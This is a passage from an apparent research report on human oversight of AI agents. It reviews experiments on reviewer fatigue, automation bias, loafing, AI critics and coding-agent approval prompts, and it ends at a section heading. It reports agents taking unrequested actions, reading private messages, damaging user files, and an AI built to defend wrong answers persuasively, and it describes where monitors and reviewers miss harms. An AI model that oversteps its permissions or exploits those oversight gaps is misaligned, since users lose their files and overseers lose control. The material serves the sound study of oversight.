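*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on people who review agents' work. It covers 11,429 reviews, by 400 people, of code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

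That looks like declining scrutiny, and Yu and colleagues favour that reading, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, more approvals and fewer comments could be a sensible response. The change also happened over months, whereas r(ℓ) describes what happens as escalations accumulate. Fitting r(ℓ) would require counting the harmful changes that reviewers missed at each workload.

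Two experiments are relevant to the flat first part of Turan's curve, where a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions. In another group, a language model allowed eight of the requested actions by itself and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions.

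Cutting the prompts almost in half didn't make people more careful, although with 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the small difference could easily be chance. With C = 25, the formula predicts that both groups would block everything. Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions, since most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same kind of weakness with plainly unwanted faults, when 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people found few defects as on tasks where people found many.

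### When more alerts help

The number of harmful actions people catch through alerts is the number the monitor flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers recognise. Lowering the threshold helps as long as the number flagged grows by a larger factor than the share recognised shrinks. In the example at the start, raising the false alarm rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent increases the number of harmful actions flagged from 7 to 9, which is worthwhile if reviewers who recognised 90 percent of them still recognise more than 70 percent. Raising the rate to 10 percent increases the number only from 9 to 9.9, so a fall from 90 to 81 percent would cancel the gain.

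The next table applies Turan's formula to the same example, with each reviewer able to review up to 50 alerts per day. The reviewers divide the alerts equally and read them in no particular order.

| False alarm rate | Harms caught by 10 reviewers (of 10) | By 100 reviewers | By 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

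Of these four settings, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is best for 10 or 100 reviewers, and 1 percent is best for 200. The best escalation rate for a given monitor depends on the review team. More alerts help when there are currently few, when the team is large, or when its members tire slowly.

Reading order can matter more than any of these. If the ten reviewers receive all 10,000 alerts from the monitor with the 1 percent false alarm rate but read the highest-scoring ones first, they catch about 7 harmful actions instead of 2.3. They reach any extra low-scoring alerts last, so those alerts can't tire them before they read the more suspicious ones. Under the formula, adding low-scoring alerts then never reduces the number caught, so the peak in safety occurs only when the queue is unsorted and reviewers tire.

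A team that reads alerts after the event can choose which to read first, but a programmer who approves an agent's actions as it proposes them has to take them in the order they come. The programmer can save attention for the dangerous actions only if the system asks about fewer harmless ones. Microsoft has made roughly this argument, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), saying that only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact should go to people.

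Sorting and selective escalation both depend on the quality of the scores. On Turan's difficult set, the system could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost every safe one too, and a stronger scoring model helped only modestly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though from a single comparison at one setting. Sending people selected cases of possible covert misbehaviour raised the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The same work points out that a reviewer who gets only a risk score must either repeat the investigation or trust the classifier, so adding checkable evidence to alerts may also increase the number one person can handle.

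If the queue is still too long, the company can slow the agents down. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests and tracking how many the reviewers catch. A company could then plot those catches against workload to measure r(ℓ) for its own staff.

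## Experiments on people who share a check with a machine or a colleague

The models in the previous sections require an assumption about how much less carefully people check when something else is checking too. Psychologists have tried to measure this effect, mostly by putting students in front of simulated control panels.

The worry is older than most of these experiments. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a process because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge argued that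 the operator won't notice if the alarm has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if engineers brought in the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough, asking a person to judge its decisions is giving them "an impossible task".

### An aid that sometimes fails

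*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without a machine's help on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

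Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

| Events | Handled correctly without the aid | With the aid |
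|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for people without it. They checked much less carefully, yet their total score was five points higher because the aid helped on the many events it got right. This advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20 events instead of 12 and people had relied on it just as heavily.

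The participants thought the aid was worse than that, guessing on average that it missed about 19 percent of events and gave wrong instructions about 18 percent of the time. If the aid had been that poor, relying on it this heavily would have lowered their scores, so they can't simply have overestimated it. People who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

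Skitka's group then compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs, each made up of a pilot at the controls and a co-pilot who shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. Across all the crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, although two people who each miss 31 percent of events independently should together miss about 10 percent. Nobody recorded what each person looked at, so the pairs may have made less effort or may have overlooked the same things.

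### Where the attention goes

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises the research on it, including an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. According to that review, people who have to do manual tasks while watching an automated one shift their attention towards the manual tasks. Eye-tracking studies support this, since operators who missed the automation's failures had looked less at its display. Two attempts to fix the problem by moving the display to the centre of the screen failed.

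Shifting attention in this way can be sensible. If a system fails once in a thousand times, people watching it will usually find nothing, while their manual task suffers. This is why the definition counts people as complacent only if they check less often than they should, not whenever they miss a failure.

Complacency seems to depend on reliability and workload together. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. When people had only the automation to watch, its reliability made no difference. In another experiment, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

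The effect of reliability isn't always visible, though. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. They detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability and gave each about equal attention. Since everyone watched all three levels at once, they may not have worked out which displays were less reliable. They did worse under higher workload. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In a monitoring stack, misses matter more because a false alarm at least brings the action to someone's attention.

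In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick task and did not find the work easier. If they had shifted all the attention they withdrew from the gauges to the joystick, they should have done better at it, so some of that attention was apparently not put to use.

### Two people in a chemical plant

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. The participants used mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Some participants believed that they alone were responsible for verifying the diagnoses, while others believed that a colleague at the next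 workstation was verifying the same ones and that only the pair's joint result counted.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the session. This is the social loafing that Sagan expected among guards. Counting diagnoses checked by either partner, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. But with only about nine pairs, a real gain of that size could easily miss significance. The evidence that individuals checked less is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a second person didn't help. The experiment could not measure how well people caught errors, because the automatic system never made one.

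*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Cymek, reports two experiments in which people monitored automation that sometimes failed. People who shared the checking with a partner, and expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance, found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person working alone.

A loss of that size doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose that someone working alone catches a share h of failures, that each partner catches 0.75h, and that their misses are independent. The pair then catches

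1 − (1 − 0.75h)²,

which is greater than h as long as h is below about 89 percent. Two loafing checkers are thus no better than one diligent checker only if the diligent one already catches nearly everything, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. When individuals are poor at the task, a pair should still do much better.

### Inspecting after a robot

Both partners in the chemical plant were human, but *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) paired people with a robot. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group believed that an industrial robot had already inspected their boards, and saw its marks around the defects. Each picture was blurred except in a small window that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each picture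 people inspected and for how long. The robot's marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

Both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each picture, took the same time over it and said they had worked hard. But people working alone found 4.2 of the five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The result is fragile because it reaches the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test. If the result is real, people working after the robot kept moving the window across the boards but paid less attention to what they saw through it. Cymek and colleagues point to a similar finding among airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong. A company that logs how long reviewers keep each agent action open would not detect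 this kind of decline in attention.

The robot more than made up for the loss. It marked 91 of the 96 defects (about 95 percent), whereas people working alone found about 80 percent. If the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together caught about 98 percent. Even if a student had stopped looking, the robot's marks would have covered more defects than a person working alone found.

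An earlier experiment described in the same paper found no measurable loafing with a robot. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls as fast and as accurately with a robot partner as alone, although they tended to report less effort. But filling bags is not a checking task, and the measures may have been too coarse to detect a small change.

### Second inspectors and rare targets

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) studied people who inspect one after the other, as radiologists and baggage screeners do. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among decoy Fs. A tenth of the images contained an E. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

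In the first experiment, with 60 people, inspection was blinded, so the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. In the other, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. The researchers had scripted these marks, which were all correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped appearing. The table gives the averages, counting a target as found by the pair if either inspector found it.

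| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found per quarter (of 9) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: targets found in last quarter (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Blinded inspectors worked as hard as people on their own and found at least as many targets. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors did, but they did not spend significantly less time or find significantly fewer targets than people working alone. In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than one person, and slightly more than two independent people would have found at the solo rate. A second inspector adds many detections when one person finds only 40 percent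 of the targets, which is consistent with the algebra.

The test with visible marks was an easy one, however, because the marks vanished completely in the last quarter. Cymek thinks the second inspectors searched more of each image in response. Reviewers get no such clue when an AI monitor flags nine harmful actions and misses the tenth. The design also cannot show how many targets second inspectors would have missed while most of the marks were still there.

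### What helped and what didn't

Blinding the second checker to the first checker's verdicts helped most where people loafed most. Cymek describes a 2022 study with Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and caught fewer defects, and they didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. Those who couldn't see the verdicts didn't loaf. Pairs caught more defects than individuals either way. In the simulated mammograms, where people had only one task, there was little loafing to prevent, and pairs found 70 percent of the targets in the last quarter when blinded and 67 percent when not. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of real mammograms, in which blinded reading had marginally better detection and slightly more false alarms.

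A company can easily hide a monitor's score from a reviewer, but a reviewer who receives only flagged actions still knows that the monitor flagged each one. To blind the reviewer, the company would have to mix in unflagged actions, which takes up review time, and withhold the monitor's reasons at least until the reviewer had made a first judgement.

Making people accountable had mixed results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, partners who expected feedback on their individual performance after the session checked and detected about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulated cockpit and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may simply be more inclined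 to feel accountable.

The difference may arise because individual feedback removes the anonymity of a shared result, and a lone pilot is not anonymous to begin with. Someone who reviews actions after a monitor falls between these two cases. The logs may show who approved an action, but an employer would have to give feedback on missed harms by planting test cases, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

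Instructions helped less. In Skitka's crew experiment, some participants were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it cut the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. But none of these measures reduced the number of events people missed when the aid was silent, the error that matters most when a monitor fails to flag a harmful action. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

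Letting people experience the machine's failures is promising, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In a 1997 document-checking experiment, which Cymek summarises, second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable first reviewer, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In a simulated inspection of copper parts, the first inspector found only 66 percent of the flaws. Second inspectors did equally well whether or not the researchers had told them that the first inspector was highly experienced, so what they saw of the first inspector's work seems to have influenced them more than the description. Airports apply a related idea when they insert fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often.

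Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Planted failures avoid part of this problem because they can test reviewers without making the monitor worse at handling real actions. But if the planted failures are too frequent, reviewers may still conclude that the monitor is useless.

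### From the laboratory to agent review

Most of these sessions lasted about an hour, so they couldn't show habits that develop over months, as may have happened among the reviewers of agents' code whom Yu and colleagues followed. Cymek expects more loafing in workplaces, where people feel less observed than in a laboratory. But someone guarding a customer database might take more care than a student who loses nothing by missing a letter E. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much. Merritt and colleagues report complacency among experts as well as novices, and Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots in two-person crews still showed automation bias.

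The tasks were also unusually easy to check, because one look at a gauge showed whether the aid was right. A reviewer who doubts a monitor's silence may have to reconstruct what an agent did over dozens of commands, and the extra effort makes it more tempting to skip the check. But people tend to loaf less on difficult tasks, where they feel their contribution isn't just a duplicate, so the net effect is hard to predict.

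People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 of 100 events, and the robot missed 5 of 96 defects. Detection rates from these experiments therefore probably overestimate the share of harmful actions people would catch if only one action in 100,000 were harmful.

The results also suggest that a reviewer's other duties affect how carefully they check. A programmer who approves an agent's requests while writing code resembles the participants with several tasks, who tended to cut their checking most. A security analyst who only reads alerts is more like the inspectors of simulated mammograms, whose detection did not decline.

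Cymek's results may overstate the benefit of teamwork, because the partners worked separately and the researchers added up their catches afterwards. In a real team, one person can talk the other out of a correct suspicion. When Skitka's students shared a screen, adding a second person had no measurable benefit. But apart from the study Bainbridge cites, none of these experiments found that a team did significantly worse than one person.

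People who could see a reliable partner's output caught fewer of the partner's misses in the flight simulator, the chemical checks and the document review, and probably on the circuit boards. They caught about 22 percent fewer than people did alone on the circuit boards, and 39 percent fewer in the flight simulator. In the earlier example of a monitor that flags 40 percent of harmful actions, losses of this size would not make total oversight worse than having no monitor, because people's catch rate for unflagged actions would have to fall by more than half. But if people and the monitor find the same cases easy, a loss of about 22 percent is enough to cancel the monitor's benefit.

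## Experiments on human raters helped by an AI critic

The aids in the previous experiments mostly either issued an alert or didn't. A critic built on a language model can also quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a confidence score. These give a reviewer more material for checking the critic, but also more reasons to believe it when it is wrong.

The most detailed test of this trade-off is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The participants came from an online recruitment site and had no special skill in fact-checking.

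The AI fact-checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

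The AI alone was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, and individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Using the human vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

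This arrangement does not catch the mistakes the AI makes confidently. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences that no person would have seen, and these make up about three-quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3 percent accuracy. A company that sends people only the actions its monitor is unsure about would also miss the monitor's confident mistakes.

### What the raters saw

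Jain and colleagues divided people into ten groups of about 72 to find out which kind of help worked. One group had no help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The last saw a "debate" between two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups. The 45 percent figure follows from the other two in its row.

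| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that made people more accurate where the AI was right without making them less accurate where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's overall verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted people where the AI was wrong, although the display warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay for being right at least 80 percent of the time, and those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still repeated the AI's mistakes.

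The last row of the table shows that a critic can weaken people's independent judgement without making the final decisions worse. People corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, but their overall accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help, though the difference was not statistically significant. At these rates, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts improves accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time, and on these sentences it was right 60.5 percent of the time.

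The debate display had no significant effect. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Debate worked better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before a debate to 57.6 percent after it.

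### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of people, many of whom had become better at fact-checking. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their unaided accuracy was 74.1 percent, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent.

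This time the critic also made the combined system slightly worse. People decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote, and the AI decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 90.3 percent when people had no help and 88.9 percent when they saw the fullest display.

The later results also cast doubt on the benefit of showing evidence. The 91.3 percent figure came from a round open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3 percent figure came from the first round. Among people from the more practised pool, overall accuracy was 90.5 percent with the evidence and 90.3 percent without it. The earlier comparison between groups, where evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, was a fairer test, but it was one of nine comparisons. In a set that size, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance up to about a fifth of the time.

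The evidence for sending uncertain sentences to people is stronger, since doing so improved on the AI alone in both rounds. But the researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured its success, which probably inflates the result a little.

Experienced raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, in which case the quotations told them little new. A wrong verdict could still mislead them. People who review agents' actions for a living are probably more like experienced raters than newcomers, so an experiment on newcomers could make a critic look more useful than it would be in practice.

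### Accuracy can hide missed errors

Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, although misses are usually much more serious for oversight. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate them. Its 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

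The rates of caught and rejected answers in this table follow from the published figures for accuracy and acceptance.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | about 40% | 2% | 25 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw the AI explanation caught only slightly more than half as many wrong answers as people who had the article. If only 1 percent of answers had been wrong and these rates had stayed the same, people with the explanation would have had the highest accuracy, about 97 percent, while still missing most of the errors. A company that judged its reviewers by accuracy would then choose the display that was worst of the three for catching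 errors.

However, the experiment's design was unfavourable to AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The AI sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Participants also couldn't read the article, so they had little to check a bad explanation against. Their task was more like reading an agent's defence of its own work than an honest critic's review. The experiment shows how much a persuasive explanation can harm people's judgement when they see it instead of the original evidence.

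The group with three passages is a better guide to what a reviewer should see. A search program chose the passages by matching words, and people still had to decide what the passages meant. This group worked faster than people with the full article and caught at least as many wrong answers. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out information they needed. On answers that drew on several parts of the article, people were less accurate on average with either shorter display than with the full text.

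### Critics that review code

CriticGPT was an early attempt to help people find faults in an AI's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to comment on errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, so that the errors were known in advance. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

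In another test, which used bugs ChatGPT had made itself, some contractors edited CriticGPT's comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They deleted comments more often than they added new ones, so they mainly removed invented bugs and trivial complaints. A reviewer who does this reduces false alarms but does not catch the bugs the critic missed. The experiment does not show whether the contractors would have found other bugs if they had read the code before seeing the comments.

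Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Such a team can still do better than people alone, as when people catch 50 percent of errors, an AI catches 80 percent and the two together catch 70 percent. A company can compare the team with people alone to see whether adding a critic reduced oversight, and with the AI alone to see whether the people are contributing anything.

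The review also found that teams did better when people were already more accurate than the AI. Jain and colleagues deliberately created that situation by sending people the sentences on which the AI was weakest.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested more directly whether a critic stops people from looking for faults on their own. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. For some reviews the developers worked alone, and for others they started from a review by ChatGPT.

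Developers working alone found a median of 50 percent of the planted faults. Developers who saw ChatGPT's reviews, which contained 42 percent of the faults on average, also found a median of 50 percent. They would have found about 71 percent if they had searched as well as those working alone and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's. If they kept every fault that ChatGPT had pointed out, they found only about one in seven of the others.

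That shortfall may have arisen partly because people and ChatGPT found the same faults easy to spot. But developers with ChatGPT's help also concentrated on the lines it had commented on, while those who worked alone commented on a wider variety of lines. Developers with ChatGPT's help reported more problems, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor, and the help didn't save them any time.

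In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted fault and told them an AI had written it. These developers usually reported all the faults. People can stop searching without harm if a critic finds every fault, but when it finds 42 percent, the faults they miss by not searching can offset the critic's entire benefit.

The experiment had so few reviews that it could easily have missed a real gain or loss of 15 percentage points. It also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited it as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. Newer critics find more faults, which should raise the total, but they may give developers even less reason to look elsewhere.

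### Checking what an agent did

Reviewing an agent can mean reading a long record of its searches, clicks and commands. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display of this record helps. They showed 12 employees of a large technology company an agent's results on web tasks, half of them wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the relevant steps.

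Accuracy rose from 72.9 percent with the ordinary display to 77.1 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct results. People caught errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong result, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

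The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's reasoning treated as met, even when that was wrong. The researchers made the checklist by hand from that same reasoning, so it wasn't an independent check. In an earlier study by the same team, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a record of a reasonable process can leave out a page that the agent failed to read.

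In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) got much better results with an AI that people could question. They used a research agent to produce a scientific paper, then planted errors that contradicted its code or logs. Four reviewers had an hour to find the errors using only the paper and the code. Four others also had the full research records and an "audit agent" that could search them, answer questions and check claims.

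The reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. Of the 33 problems they reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of the other group's 21. One reviewer used evidence from the paper's figures to dispute an error that the audit agent had flagged, and the agent withdrew it.

When people alone find almost nothing, there is little human scrutiny for an assistant to reduce. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from the benefit of the records, because one group had both and the other had neither. With four people in each group, it also gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. It didn't test how many of these planted errors the audit agent would have found by itself. On a different project, audit agents with no human help did very well at identifying the 25 falsified claims in a set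 of 50, so the reviewers may have contributed less than the comparison suggests.

The checklist in one experiment repeated the agent's conclusions about its own work, whereas the audit agent in the other could go back to the code and logs and point reviewers to them. This difference fits the results from DeepMind and from Irons and colleagues, where people did best with material they could judge for themselves. For an agent that has deleted a file, this might include the user's request, the exact command and a list of what the command removed. A reviewer could examine these before reading the monitor's opinion that the deletion was safe.

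### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to protect people's judgement is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other designs that force people to think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so if a company lets its reviewers choose, they may pick a less effective one.

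Tufano and colleagues likewise suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this. Going by their figures, developers who first reviewed the code alone would find about half of the planted faults, and ChatGPT's review could then raise the total to as much as 71 percent, if the developers and ChatGPT missed faults independently and the developers accepted its correct comments. The developers in the experiment saved no time by seeing the AI's review first, so this order might not take much longer.

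Making a first judgement without the AI would take more effort for someone who reviews agents, because they may need its help to find the relevant part of a long record. A company could require a first judgement only for actions with serious consequences and for a random sample of the rest. A search tool could show the reviewer the relevant commands and files without showing the monitor's verdict.

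People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may still abandon a correct one after reading a persuasive but mistaken explanation. But if the software records both answers, the company can use planted test cases to count how often the advice corrected a reviewer and how often it led one to drop a correct suspicion.

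## Coding agents: approval prompts and the automated reviewer that replaced them

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on more than a thousand people, planting a request to run a plainly dangerous command among the routine requests in a coding task. Most of them approved it. Anthropic has since made a classifier review requests by default instead of the user. The classifier judged the same commands as the people, so we can work out how much each would add to the other.

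### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. The user could approve the request, reject it, or tell the software not to ask again about commands of that kind. Users could also write allow-rules for commands they trusted, or start a session with all prompts turned off.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to read approval requests less carefully as their number grows. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and by August the figure was 97 percent. These rates are consistent with fatigue but don't establish it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives.

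Users reject far more of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, about 39 percent, so they evidently read some of them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had worn them out. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command that began with "python". Many people who nominally approved commands by hand therefore never saw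 some of the riskiest ones.

Developers describe the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. People probably overstate their care in such surveys, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower than reported.

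Reading prompts carefully doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

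### How the classifier took over

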